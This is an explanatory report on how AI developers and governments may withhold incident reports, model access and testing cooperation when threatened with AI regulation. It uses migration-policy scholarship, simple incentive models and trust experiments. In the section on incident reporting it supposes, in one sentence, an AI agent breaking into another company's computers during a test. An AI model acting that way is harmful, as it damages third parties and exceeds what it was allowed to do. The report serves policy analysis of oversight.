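# How governments and companies withdraw cooperation when threatened with AI rules

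## What reverse conditionality means and what AI regulators depend on

Governments that regulate advanced AI depend on cooperation from companies and other governments. They need companies to report accidents, let outsiders test their models and keep selling their products under the new rules, and they need other governments to share their experts' findings. A company or government facing a rule sometimes withholds some of this cooperation or demands something in return for it. Political scientists who study European migration policy call a similar practice reverse conditionality.

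In May 2026 the European Commission, the executive branch of the European Union, wanted to examine two new AI models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI had offered it access to one of them, GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic had held four or five meetings with the Commission about the other, Mythos, without granting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The EU already had an AI law, but the Commission's powers to enforce it on such models began only on 2 August 2026, so until then it depended on what the companies volunteered.

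Anthropic's reluctance in those weeks is poor evidence of reverse conditionality. The company had limited Mythos to selected partners in April, saying it feared the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported. The episode does show that a regulator can have a law and still lack what it needs to apply it.

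### Where the term comes from

Conditionality means offering benefits for cooperation or threatening losses for refusing it. In older writing on EU foreign policy, the conditions concerned human rights and democracy. Tittel-Mosser (2018), in *Reversed Conditionality in EU External Migration Policy*, quotes Smith's 1998 definition, which ties benefits such as aid, trade concessions or membership of an international organisation to progress on both. The EU later used the same method to get countries outside the EU to help with migration.

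*Conditionality in Migration Cooperation* (2023), written by Victoria Rietig and Marie Walter-Franke for the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), lists seven tools: visas, aid, trade, military cooperation, police cooperation, diplomatic attention and legal routes for migrants. Each can be used as a reward or a punishment. For example, a third country's citizens may get cheaper visas or face higher fees, and its police may join European training programmes or lose access to European intelligence.

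Tittel-Mosser credits the idea of a reversal to the migration scholar Jean-Pierre Cassarino, who described it in 2007. The EU wanted Morocco to sign a readmission agreement, a treaty that obliges a country to take back people the EU expels. But Morocco, supposedly the weaker side, set a condition of its own. Until 2006, it refused to sign unless the EU concluded such agreements with other African countries too. The EU could not push hard because it needed Morocco's help with border control and regional security.

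Tittel-Mosser built on this with interviews in Europe and Morocco and a study of the projects under the EU's migration partnership with Morocco. She uses "reversed conditionality" to describe a third country taking over the initiative in bargaining and demanding financial or political support in return for its cooperation. She also gives the example of Turkey, which would sign a readmission agreement only if the EU lifted visa requirements for Turkish citizens. On her account, a government that knows the EU needs its cooperation can make such demands even if the EU hasn't threatened it.

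Five years later Rietig and Walter-Franke gave the term a different meaning. They use it for an unintended effect of European pressure, in which a third country reacts to threats by cutting back border patrols or helping migrants travel onward. This version requires a prior threat but not a demand for concessions. The evidence is practitioners' testimony from DGAP's 53 confidential interviews, and the researchers could not always check interviewees' claims about the effects of pressure.

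In *A Strategic–Relational Approach to European Union Enlargement*, Tzifakis and Vasdoka borrowed the term from Tittel-Mosser and applied it to the Western Balkan states that hope to join the EU. They argue that leaders in the region link their help with something the EU fears, such as a crisis in Kosovo or growing Russian influence, to gentler treatment of their countries' applications. They call the practice reactive, a possible response to the EU's own conditions, and say it rests on an implicit threat that regional security will worsen.

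The paper's cases vary more than its definition suggests. When the EU criticised irregularities in Serbia's elections of December 2023, the Serbian government moved closer to Russia, which the paper interprets as a response to pressure. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, said in 2015 that Albania and Kosovo would unite either within the EU or in reaction to its "blindness or laziness". He was complaining about slow progress more than responding to a particular penalty. Neither government got the entry requirements lowered, though the EU tolerated Serbia's democratic decline.

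In this report, reverse conditionality means that the target of a regulatory threat responds by reducing its cooperation or making it depend on concessions. A regulatory threat is a rule, fine or restriction that a government has proposed, announced or put into force but has not yet applied to the target, which is the company or government facing it. For AI rules, the presence of a threat matters more than the presence of a demand, because haggling with a regulator when no rule is in prospect is evidence of a company's bargaining power but not of the effect of rules. This definition is close to Rietig and Walter-Franke's and includes Tittel-Mosser's bargaining as one possible response.

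Applying the term to AI is an imperfect analogy. A third country owes the EU no help with migration unless it agrees to provide it, whereas a company that sells a model in the EU is already subject to EU law and can be fined for refusing to cooperate. A company can also leave a market, while Morocco's location on the Mediterranean is fixed. Weaker border patrols may eventually show up in arrival figures, but an incident report that nobody wrote leaves no trace. The analogy is closest for governments, and for companies in areas where their help is still voluntary.

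### What regulators need, and how much of it the law compels

Four laws define most of the duties at issue. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks, since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since 2 August 2026. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these models. The EU has postponed the separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as recruitment software and medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028.

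The American laws are state laws covering frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places additional duties, such as registration, on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

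| What regulators need | EU AI Act | California, New York, Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Compulsory for the most powerful models; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Compulsory. California: within 15 days, since January 2026. New York: within 72 hours, in some cases 24, from 1 January 2027. Illinois: similar duties from the start of 2027 |
| Access to models for testing | The Commission has had the power to evaluate models since 2 August 2026 | Voluntary towards state officials; Illinois adds independent audits from 2027 |
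| Technical documents | Compulsory since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Developers must publish safety frameworks, from the same dates as above |
| Products on the market | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Training within reach of the law | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Exchange between governments' AI institutes | Voluntary for foreign governments | Voluntary for foreign governments |

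The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, even just for refusing an information request, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the European fine is large enough to matter much when a company with several billion dollars in revenue decides whether to cooperate.

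All four laws require incident reports, but regulators still depend on the company to notice an incident and decide whether it counts as one. In the EU the duty applies to providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most powerful models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that these providers received additional questions about this part of the law when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, called the Office's approach before that date very cooperative.

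In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and some researchers complained that the Act's most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. They have a point, because a provider can answer every question on a form while telling the AI Office little, and it is not fined for an answer that merely lacks detail.

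The EU also has a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which gives providers a voluntary way to show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. A company that declines to sign it still has those duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

The laws differ most on access to models. The Commission has had powers to evaluate models since August 2026, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when those powers began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. None of the duties that The Paypers and National Law Review list for the three American states gives officials a right to test a model. New York has set up a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced systems independently, but the centre will presumably need developers' permission to test unreleased ones.

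None of the four laws obliges a company to offer a product. But regulators have reasons to want products on their market, because their residents can use them and because a regulator's power over a foreign company often depends on the company doing business there. The EU's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the Union, wherever its headquarters are, but a model that nobody offers there is much harder for the EU to regulate.

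For the same reason, where a company trains its models matters less than one might expect. New York's law applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate wholly or partly in the state, so a developer that moved its training elsewhere and kept its New York customers would still be covered. But the state would lose its claim over models that the developer trained and used internally and never offered to New Yorkers. Those models matter to regulators, and New York's rules call for regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from a large developer's internal use of its models.

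Governments share information with each other out of goodwill. In April 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and published its findings, which authorities elsewhere in Europe could then read. Most of those authorities had little contact with Anthropic. Politico spoke with officials from eight European national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's confirmed that it had opened talks with the company about Mythos, The Decoder reported. No European law or US state law could have made the British share their results. A government can also obstruct companies that are willing to cooperate, as the White House did that year when it restricted foreign access to Mythos.

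### What counts as withdrawal

A target withdraws cooperation when it gives less information, access, product or joint work than it did before, or than it would have given without the threat. Comparing with the past is fairly easy where records exist, but the second comparison is much harder because nobody can observe the same company without the threat.

Non-compliance, the breach of a legal duty, only partly overlaps with withdrawal. Anthropic broke no rule when it did not give the Commission access to Mythos in May 2026. Since August, a provider that refuses a formal request for information risks a fine, so a refusal can now be both a withdrawal and a breach. A company that keeps answering such requests but ends its informal briefings has withdrawn cooperation without breaking a rule.

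A target that is only lobbying argues against a rule but keeps cooperating as before. A developer that campaigns against the RAISE Act and still files its incident reports on time is lobbying. If it tells the governor that it will stop helping the Binghamton centre unless the legislature amends the Act, it is using reverse conditionality. Companies often do both, and their public statements seldom make clear whether they are predicting a consequence or threatening one.

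A government can also retaliate against a foreign technology rule with tariffs, which impose a new cost in another field, or it can withdraw cooperation, for example by telling its own AI institute to stop sharing test results. Only the second can reduce what the regulator knows about AI models, which matters for safety.

A company's inability to cooperate is the easiest case to mistake for unwillingness. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received access to Mythos 5 in September 2026, more than three months after Anthropic had signalled that the EU would get it. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), the two sides spent months negotiating over the type and scope of access, and the American restrictions complicated the talks. Part of the delay was outside Anthropic's control, though the public record does not show how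 much, so the dates alone cannot establish that the company was stalling.

Cooperation can also lapse without an apparent threat. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, noted that neither ENISA nor the British institute got the newer Mythos 5.1, and that Anthropic had reportedly never before left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. This is less access than in the past, but it would be reverse conditionality only if Anthropic was responding to a rule, and Business Standard's account doesn't mention one.

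### Three motives for holding back

A target acts from self-protection when it withholds something because the regulator, or someone else, could use it against the target. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their practices. A frank answer helps the AI Office understand the risk, but it may also help the Commission build a case for a fine, so a cautious lawyer would advise answering narrowly. The example shows why a company might be tempted to do so, but nothing in Uuk's account suggests that either company did.

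A target with a leverage motive withholds cooperation, or threatens to, in order to change the regulator's decision. Turkey's position on readmission is a clear example, because Turkey said both what it would give and what it wanted. Leverage works only if the regulator knows that cooperation is on offer and what the target wants in return, whereas a company that withholds cooperation to protect itself would rather nobody noticed.

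The cost-avoidance motive is simpler, because it arises when complying costs more than the market or the relationship is worth. Tzifakis and Vasdoka describe a standard account of EU enlargement in which governments carry out reforms when they expect the benefits of membership to outweigh the burden of the reforms. A large foreign developer with few customers in New York could similarly weigh the cost of registration, 72-hour incident reports and regular risk summaries against the revenue from those customers, and might stop serving the state. Such a company has nothing to hide and wants no concession, so an offer of confidentiality would not address its reason for leaving.

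A threat can also lead a target to cooperate more, in the hope of making the rule unnecessary or milder, which is called pre-emption. OpenAI offered the Commission access in May 2026, three months before the Commission could demand anything. That timing fits pre-emption, but it fits LaCasse's explanation equally well. *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* placed the offer among moves by competitors to present themselves as alternatives while access to the leading systems was uncertain.

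## Why a threat can raise or lower cooperation: a simple model

OpenAI's offer of access in May 2026 and a cautious lawyer's advice to tell the Commission as little as possible could both be sensible responses to the same law. Which response makes sense for a target depends largely on whether cooperating makes a penalty more or less likely. The model below shows why. It is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers, and nobody has tested it against data.

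### The decision to cooperate

In this model, a developer must decide how fully to tell a regulator about a safety incident. Cooperating brings a benefit B, such as a better relationship with the regulator, and a burden K in staff time, legal fees and exposed trade secrets. Withholding information brings a loss W, perhaps from bad publicity if the story comes out. The regulator may also impose a sanction that causes the developer a loss L, with probability p₁ if the developer cooperates and p₀ if it withholds.

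On average, cooperating is worth B − K − p₁L to the developer, and withholding is worth −W − p₀L. It therefore cooperates when

B − K + W ≥ (p₁ − p₀)L

The left side contains every reason to cooperate apart from the sanction. The right side is the extra penalty the developer can expect from cooperating.

Suppose B − K is 2 and W is 1, so the left side is 3. Suppose also that the developer has a 30 per cent chance of a sanction if it reports frankly but only 10 per cent if it keeps quiet, because the regulator would probably never find out. If the sanction is 10, reporting frankly adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the expected penalty, which is less than 3, so the developer cooperates. If the sanction is 20, reporting frankly adds 4, so the developer withholds. The turning point is a sanction of 15. A legislature that doubled the fine from 10 to 20 to make companies take reporting more seriously would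 therefore cause this developer to stop reporting.

With the probabilities swapped, the developer has a 10 per cent chance of a sanction if it cooperates and a 30 per cent chance if it withholds. The right side becomes −2 for a sanction of 10 and −4 for a sanction of 20. The developer cooperates in both cases, and the larger sanction gives it more reason to. Whether a sanction encourages or discourages cooperation depends on which of p₁ and p₀ is larger, and increasing the sanction strengthens that effect.

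A single law can create both incentives. A provider that ignores a formal request from the AI Office risks a fine for refusing, but a detailed reply may reveal a breach. The model predicts that such a provider will reply promptly and say little. It also predicts that a higher fine for refusing requests would produce more replies, while a higher fine for the breaches that replies reveal would make them less detailed. Economists study the second effect in models of self-reporting.

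A threat can also raise cooperation, so the first example doesn't show that threats usually backfire. Suppose cooperating is expensive, so that B − K is −2 and the left side is −1. Without a sanction, the developer withholds. If its chance of being sanctioned is 10 per cent when it cooperates and 30 per cent when it withholds, it starts to cooperate once the sanction reaches 5. Ordinary deterrence like this is the standard remedy for the cost-avoidance motive, provided that the sanction falls on those who withhold and that the target can't escape it by leaving.

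The model treats p₁ and p₀ as known, but a real company has to guess them. Its guess about p₀ depends on how good it thinks the regulator is at finding things out. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this guess for AI companies under a system of licensed private regulators. Each regulator first chooses whether to pay for good detection tools. The companies observe that choice and then choose a strategy: always develop safely, never do so, or do so only if the regulator has invested in good detection. A low-quality regulator in this model catches nobody. A good enough one can move companies from all being unsafe to all being safe, though not at every level of risk and competitive pressure.

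The paper is about safe development rather than disclosure, and it assumes that companies can see exactly how capable their regulator is. But its logic also applies to withheld information. The AI Office's evaluation unit is small, so a company has little reason to think the Office would discover an incident inside the company's systems without being told. That keeps p₀ low, and when p₀ is low, a large fine for the underlying breach gives the company a reason to stay silent.

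### Cooperating to prevent a rule

When a rule is only a proposal, L can stand for the burden it would impose, and p₁ and p₀ for the chances that it passes with and without voluntary cooperation. If cooperation makes the rule less likely, p₁ is below p₀, and a more burdensome proposal leads to more cooperation. Economists have modelled this effect, called pre-emption, for environmental policy.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) assumes that consumers who want regulation must pay to enter politics, because they have to organise and campaign. Firms can act first by restraining themselves. The model resembles those in which a company tries to deter new competitors by hurting any that enter its market, except that here firms keep consumers out of politics by making them better off.

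In an invented example, a strict rule would be worth 10 to consumers, and campaigning for it would cost them 4. If firms do nothing, campaigning gains consumers 6. If firms voluntarily provide improvements worth 7, the rule would add only 3, so campaigning is no longer worthwhile. Consumers end up with 7 instead of 6, and firms avoid the rest of the strict rule's burden. If campaigning costs only 2, firms must provide more than 8 to prevent it. If it costs more than 10, there is no real threat, and firms have no reason to do anything.

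Maxwell and colleagues also looked for this effect in data on toxic chemical releases. They used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a sign that the threat of regulation had increased, and found that the greater threat led firms to release less. This is evidence of pre-emption, but the measure is indirect, because members may also put pressure on a factory as customers, employees or neighbours, whether or not regulation is likely.

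In the model, people who might campaign for a rule must be able to see the firms' restraint and tell how much the rule would add. Both conditions are harder to meet in AI. Outsiders can measure a factory's chemical releases in tonnes, but it is much harder for them to judge the value of a developer's promise to test its models carefully. A developer could therefore sometimes prevent a proposed rule by making commitments that are worth less than they appear.

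Firms under regulatory pressure may act voluntarily for reasons other than avoiding a rule. Innes and Sam (2008), who studied voluntary pollution reduction, listed several from earlier research. Firms may want to avoid liability or boycotts. They may hope for fewer inspections, in which case cooperating reduces p₁ directly. Or they may want to encourage a tighter standard, because it would raise their rivals' costs by more than their own. A firm with that last motive wants the rule, so its cooperation doesn't show that the threat worried it.

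In a public voluntary agreement, a government offers firms modest technical help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) uses a more general model than earlier papers, which had treated these agreements as a cheap and efficient way to pre-empt clumsier regulation. In Lyon's model, they may instead be weak tools that a government uses because political opposition has made an environmental tax impossible. A government that can no longer carry out its threat may therefore still be able to announce that many companies have joined its scheme. The number of participants reveals little about whether the threat worked unless we also know what the companies gave up.

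### When a threat to withdraw is believable

So far, the target in the model takes the sanction as given and decides how to respond. A target with a leverage motive instead announces in advance that it will withdraw cooperation, which works only if the regulator believes it.

Suppose a developer says it will stop selling its chatbot in a state if the legislature passes a bill, and the bill passes. Leaving would save the developer S in compliance costs and cost it X in lost business. The developer carries out its threat only if S is greater than X. If S is 5 and X is 8, leaving would cost it 3 overall, so the threat was a bluff and the developer stays and complies.

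A reputation for toughness can make an otherwise empty threat believable. The developer may expect other legislatures to take its next threat more seriously if it carries this one out. If that is worth 4, the developer gains 5 + 4 = 9 by leaving and loses 8, so the threat is believable. If it is worth only 2, the gain is 7 and the threat is not believable. This suggests that developers facing similar bills in many places have more reason to follow through than developers facing just one.

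When S is greater than X even without counting reputation, the developer would leave even if it had no hope of changing the law. Its announcement is then a correct forecast, and its motive is to avoid costs. Public warnings are therefore hard to interpret, because the most credible ones may come from companies that aren't bargaining at all. A useful test is whether the company would stay if the law remained as it is but the regulator made compliance cheaper, for example by accepting documents that the company already prepares for another government. A company avoiding costs should then stay, but one that wants to defeat the bill itself would continue to object.

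The regulator then yields only if it expects to lose more from the withdrawal than the rule is worth. Suppose the rule is worth 6 to the regulator, and it would lose 10 if the developer withdrew. It yields if it thinks the developer is more than 60 per cent likely to follow through. If it would lose only 5, it should keep the rule even if it is certain that the developer will leave. It may also expect that yielding would encourage further threats, which gives it more reason to keep the rule.

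For many of the things that AI regulators need, these two conditions are hard to meet together. A developer loses almost nothing by ending informal briefings, so a threat to do so is easy to believe, but a regulator may not give up a law to keep them. Losing a popular product would hurt a government much more, but because the product is popular, withdrawing it would also hurt the company selling it. Leverage should be strongest where withdrawal hurts the target little and the regulator a lot. Early access to an unreleased model with dangerous capabilities may be such a case, at least where no law requires it.

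How much a target stands to lose also depends on what other governments do. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) assumes that governments use AI rules, privacy law and intellectual property law to promote national interests against one another, while companies act strategically within this competition and sometimes try to capture the rules. Lancieri draws on historical examples from competition policy, privacy, intellectual property and cloud computing. The result is a trade-off between the dangers of regulatory arbitrage, in which companies take advantage of differences between countries' rules, and fragmentation, in which companies face conflicting national requirements. Lancieri expects this to push countries with similar interests towards common rules in "clubs", but expects divergent interests and high stakes to push them back towards isolation.

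A club of countries with common rules would make a company's threat to leave less believable. It would change X, because a company that refuses one small country's rule loses one small market, but one that refuses the same rule in a club of twenty countries loses all twenty markets. Common rules should also reduce S, since the company can meet one set of requirements instead of twenty. However, a government outside the club may offer companies a base precisely because the club's members have agreed on stricter rules.

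### A weak rule that reduces safety without any refusal

Threatening one company with regulation can also reduce another company's effort. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled two kinds of company. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as a medical screening tool. In their model, weak safety rules that apply only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than having no rules.

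The regulator moves first, announcing a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to share revenue. Next, the generalist brings the technology to safety level β₀ at a cost of c₀β₀². Finally, the specialist raises it to β₁ at a cost of c₁(β₁ − β₀)². Revenue is rβ₁, so in this version customers pay only for safety. Each company maximises its own profit, and either can abandon the project, in which case both earn nothing. Because the costs are quadratic, each further step in safety costs more than the last, and two companies sharing the work can do it more cheaply than one.

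In the paper's main example, c₀, c₁ and r all equal 1. Without regulation, the final safety level is 0.5. The regulator sets a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist alone, which looks harmless because it is just below that level. The figures below come from applying the paper's formulas to an equal split of revenue.

| Rule | Safety when the generalist hands over | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
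|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the generalist stops investing in safety because it knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 anyway and will still make a tiny profit. The specialist pays for all of the safety work, and the result is slightly less safe than before. Without the rule, the generalist couldn't have done this profitably, because the specialist would have added only 0.25 to whatever safety level it received from the generalist.

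Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum below the unregulated level has this effect whenever costs are quadratic and both companies receive part of the revenue. The range of harmful minimums widens as the generalist's share of the revenue grows. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't backfire in this way. The danger comes from rules that apply only to the downstream company and set a standard slightly below existing practice.

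The third row shows the opposite result. With suitable minimums for both companies, safety doubles and both earn more. They couldn't have reached this outcome through a promise without a rule to make it binding, because the specialist moves last and would save money by doing less than it had agreed. On this view, a company might ask for regulation to get assurance about its business partners, which gives it another reason to cooperate when it expects a rule.

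The paper also models companies that invest in both performance and safety. In one numerical example with three specialists, a minimum of 1.2 that applied only to the specialists lowered safety for two of them and for the three combined. Adding a minimum of 0.8 for the generalist avoided this.

The generalist in the second row has withdrawn cooperation in the sense that it contributes less than it would have without the rule, and it does so to avoid costs. But it breaks no rule, refuses no request and makes no demand, and the regulator never threatened it. The model assumes that the regulator can measure safety perfectly and that nobody breaks the rules, so it can't explain why a company would hide an incident. It is useful in practice as a warning to check the generalist too, because a regulator that checked only the specialist would find full compliance.

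### What threats do to goodwill

All these models assume that the parties respond to gains and losses. Laboratory experiments suggest that people may also respond to the attitudes they see in whoever makes the threat, such as distrust or greed.

For *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, Fehr and Rockenbach (2003) recruited 238 students at the University of Bonn and paired them anonymously. One student in each pair was the investor and the other the trustee, and both began with ten units of money. The investor could send up to ten units to the trustee, and the experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent. The investor also stated how much he or she wanted back, and the trustee then decided how much to return. Each pair played once, so a trustee who cared only about money would return nothing.

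In the main experiment, 24 pairs played this basic game. Another 45 pairs played a version in which the investor could threaten to fine the trustee four units for returning less than the investor had asked for. Thirty investors threatened the fine and 15 chose not to. Trustees returned 30.3 per cent of the tripled money when threatened with the fine and 47.6 per cent when the investor had chosen not to threaten it. In the basic game, where no fine was possible, they returned 40.6 per cent.

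The fine did harm mainly when investors made a greedy demand. Returning two-thirds of the tripled money would leave both players with the same amount. When investors asked for more than that and threatened the fine, trustees returned 22 per cent on average, and 46 per cent returned nothing. When investors asked for more than two-thirds but did not threaten the fine, trustees returned 60.1 per cent. For more modest demands, the fine's effect was small and not statistically significant.

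This behaviour is hard to reconcile with the inequality at the start of this section. The fine applied only to trustees who returned too little, so p₁ was 0 and p₀ was 1, and the threat should have increased cooperation or left it unchanged. The fine was too small to force anyone to return a large sum, since investors typically asked for far more than four units. That explains why the threat didn't raise returns, but not why returns fell. The model can fit this result if we assume that a threat seen as unfair reduces B, the value that the target places on cooperating. If the threat lowered B − K from 2 to 0 in the first numerical example, the developer would begin to withhold at a sanction of 5 instead of 15.

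Fehr and List (2004), in *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives*, ran nearly the same game with 76 chief executives of Costa Rican coffee mills and 126 Costa Rican students. The executives played for ten times the students' stakes and earned about $65 on average. They trusted one another more than the students did and returned more for any given amount received.

| Share of the tripled money returned | Fine threatened | Fine available but not used | No fine possible |
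|---|---|---|---|
| Students in Bonn | 30.3% | 47.6% | 40.6% |
| Chief executives in Costa Rica | 32.7% | 61.4% | 44.1% |
| Students in Costa Rica | 34.9% | 52.9% | 31.6% |

In all three groups, people returned most when the other player could have threatened them and chose not to. There is weaker evidence that people return less under threat than when no threat is possible. The executives did so, but the difference was only marginally significant in the regressions, and the Costa Rican students returned slightly more under threat. Averaged over threatened and unthreatened pairs, the executives returned 44 per cent whether or not a fine was possible, because the goodwill gained by players who chose not to threaten offset what others lost by threatening.

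Part of the gap between the first two columns could also reflect which investors chose to threaten. In Bonn, investors who chose not to threaten a fine sent more money, 8.7 units compared with 6.8 for those who did. After controlling for the amount sent and the size of the demand, Fehr and Rockenbach still found that the fine reduced returns by about 4.6 units. But investors decided for themselves whether to threaten, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between the two versions of the game.

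Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested control instead of fines, in an experiment where one player, the principal, could either require a minimum level of effort from another, the agent, or leave the agent free to choose. Most agents reduced their effort when the principal imposed a minimum, and many said this was because they felt distrusted. A legal minimum standard is similar in some ways, so the result would worry regulators if it held generally, but it may not. *Hidden Costs of Control* (2010) describes three repetitions of the experiment's low and medium levels of control, with 364 subjects, whose results largely conflicted with the original. Agents did react badly to control, but mostly only a little. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) describe mixed evidence from laboratories in different countries on whether these hidden costs outweigh the benefits of control. They suggest that countries' institutions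 may affect how people react, but note that systematic evidence was missing.

These effects probably don't carry over fully to companies. The executives in Costa Rica showed them despite their business experience, but they were playing for their own money against an anonymous stranger. The lawyers, managers and board who shape a developer's response to the AI Office have duties to shareholders and are less free to act on resentment. The fine of four units was also small compared with what the trustees could keep, whereas the largest European fines can make a refusal expensive no matter how insulted a company feels.

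A regulator also differs from the investor in the experiments, who wanted the money personally. Trustees reacted most strongly when the investor was trying to take the larger share. A regulator asking for incident reports normally acts for the public and applies the same rule to all comparable companies. Fehr and Rockenbach point out that sanctions increase cooperation in other experiments, where players punish people who take advantage of a group. They attribute the difference to whether people regard the sanction as legitimate. A developer that thinks a rule is meant to protect domestic competitors may therefore react differently from one that merely thinks it is expensive.

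The experiments are most relevant to cooperation that individual employees control and the law doesn't require. For example, a safety researcher can choose whether to phone an official about an odd test result, and a policy team can choose whether to offer a briefing before anyone asks. Nobody can fine them for choosing not to, so this cooperation depends more on their willingness than compulsory reporting does. The experiments are even less useful for predicting how governments react, because a minister's response to a foreign threat also depends on voters and allies. Data on actual sanction threats between states are better evidence for that.

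## Withholding incident reports and safety data

A safety researcher who phones an official about an odd test result does so voluntarily. Companies are legally required to file incident reports, but the regulator seldom sees the internal process that leads to one.

### Where a report can stop

Suppose a developer's AI agent breaks into another company's computers during a test. Nobody will know unless somebody reads the logs. Whoever finds the break-in has to record it where colleagues will see it. A manager or lawyer then decides whether it meets the legal definition of an incident. If it does, the company has a deadline for telling the regulator, and somebody has to choose how much detail to give.

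A company can withhold information at any of these points. It can leave the logs unread, discuss the break-in only by phone, or call the event a failed test. It can keep investigating past the deadline on the ground that it isn't yet sure what happened, or file on time but write only two sentences. The earlier the process stops, the less a regulator can find afterwards. An inspector can tell from the date that a report is late and can compare a thin report with the company's files, but if nobody read the logs, there are no findings to check.

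Companies with nothing to hide also fail to report incidents. According to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation on Danish aviation (Christensen, 2007), people report only if they recognise that something happened, know the reporting system, find it easy to use, see some value in reporting and are not too afraid of the consequences. Of these conditions, only the last has much to do with the threat of AI rules, so a developer with poor monitoring and an awkward reporting form will send few reports under any law.

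A company can have a good reason not to look for problems. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) studied American companies that audit their own compliance with environmental law. They point out that finding a problem may make the regulator more likely to find it too, or companies may at least believe it does. The people who learn of a violation through an audit may include a disgruntled employee, who could tell the regulator.

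### What reporting costs a company

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) added self-reporting to the standard economic model of law enforcement, in which an authority catches offenders only some of the time. In an invented example of how the result works, a firm has caused an incident that the regulator has a 10 per cent chance of discovering, and the fine is $1,000,000. Silence therefore costs the firm $100,000 on average. A firm that cares only about expected cost will report the incident if the fine for self-reported incidents is less than $100,000.

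Charging a firm $99,000 for an incident it reports, instead of the $1,000,000 fine it would face if caught, barely weakens deterrence. If an unreported incident has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the firm expects to pay about $100,000 whether or not it reports, so it has almost the same reason to be careful. Kaplow and Shavell argue that the regulator also saves the money it would have spent on catching the firm. The firm faces less risk too, because it pays a certain sum and avoids a small chance of a very large fine.

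The calculation changes if the report can be used to justify new rules. Suppose the firm expects reporting to add $60,000 to its future regulatory costs. Reporting now costs the charge plus $60,000, so the firm would report only if the charge were below $40,000. If the added regulation cost $130,000, the firm would keep quiet even if there were no charge. The regulator could then get the report only by paying for it or by making silence more expensive. Doubling the chance of detection to 20 per cent would raise the cost of silence to $200,000, and the firm would then report if the charge were below $70,000.

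Firms withhold incident reports to protect themselves, and in AI, future regulation may well be the larger concern. Legislators are still writing the rules, and a single alarming report could influence them. New rules would also apply to the reporting firm's rivals, which makes the rules less damaging to that firm but gives the whole industry a reason to want it to stay silent.

The firm in this example already knows what happened. Suppose instead that it thinks there is an even chance that an incident occurred, and that investigating would cost $20,000. If it doesn't investigate, its expected cost is half of $100,000, or $50,000. If it investigates and reports anything it finds, its expected cost is $20,000 plus half the charge. It will therefore investigate only if the charge is below $60,000, although it would report a known incident at any charge below $100,000. At a charge of $80,000,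 for example, it would report an incident it knew about but would not investigate whether one had occurred.

### Reading silence as bad news

A second branch of economics covers what outsiders should conclude when a company says nothing. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) independently concluded that buyers should assume the worst about a seller who stays silent, provided the seller certainly has the information, can prove it and can disclose it for free.

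Suppose five developers had 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 serious incidents last year. If they all keep quiet, outsiders assume each had the average, 2. The developers with 0 and 1 look better if they publish, so they do. The average among the silent is now 3, so the developer with 2 publishes. That leaves 3 and 4, with an average of 3.5, so the developer with 3 publishes too. The last one can stay silent, but outsiders now know that it had 4, even though no law required anyone to publish.

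The argument fails when outsiders can't tell whether a company has anything to disclose. If the example included five more developers with the same range of incidents but no records of them, those five would have nothing to publish, and outsiders would expect 2 incidents from each. The original developers with 3 and 4 incidents could then stay silent without being distinguished from those five. Outsiders would expect an average of about 2.4 incidents from the seven silent developers, which is lower than the 3 or 4 the two would have to report. The other three would publish as before.

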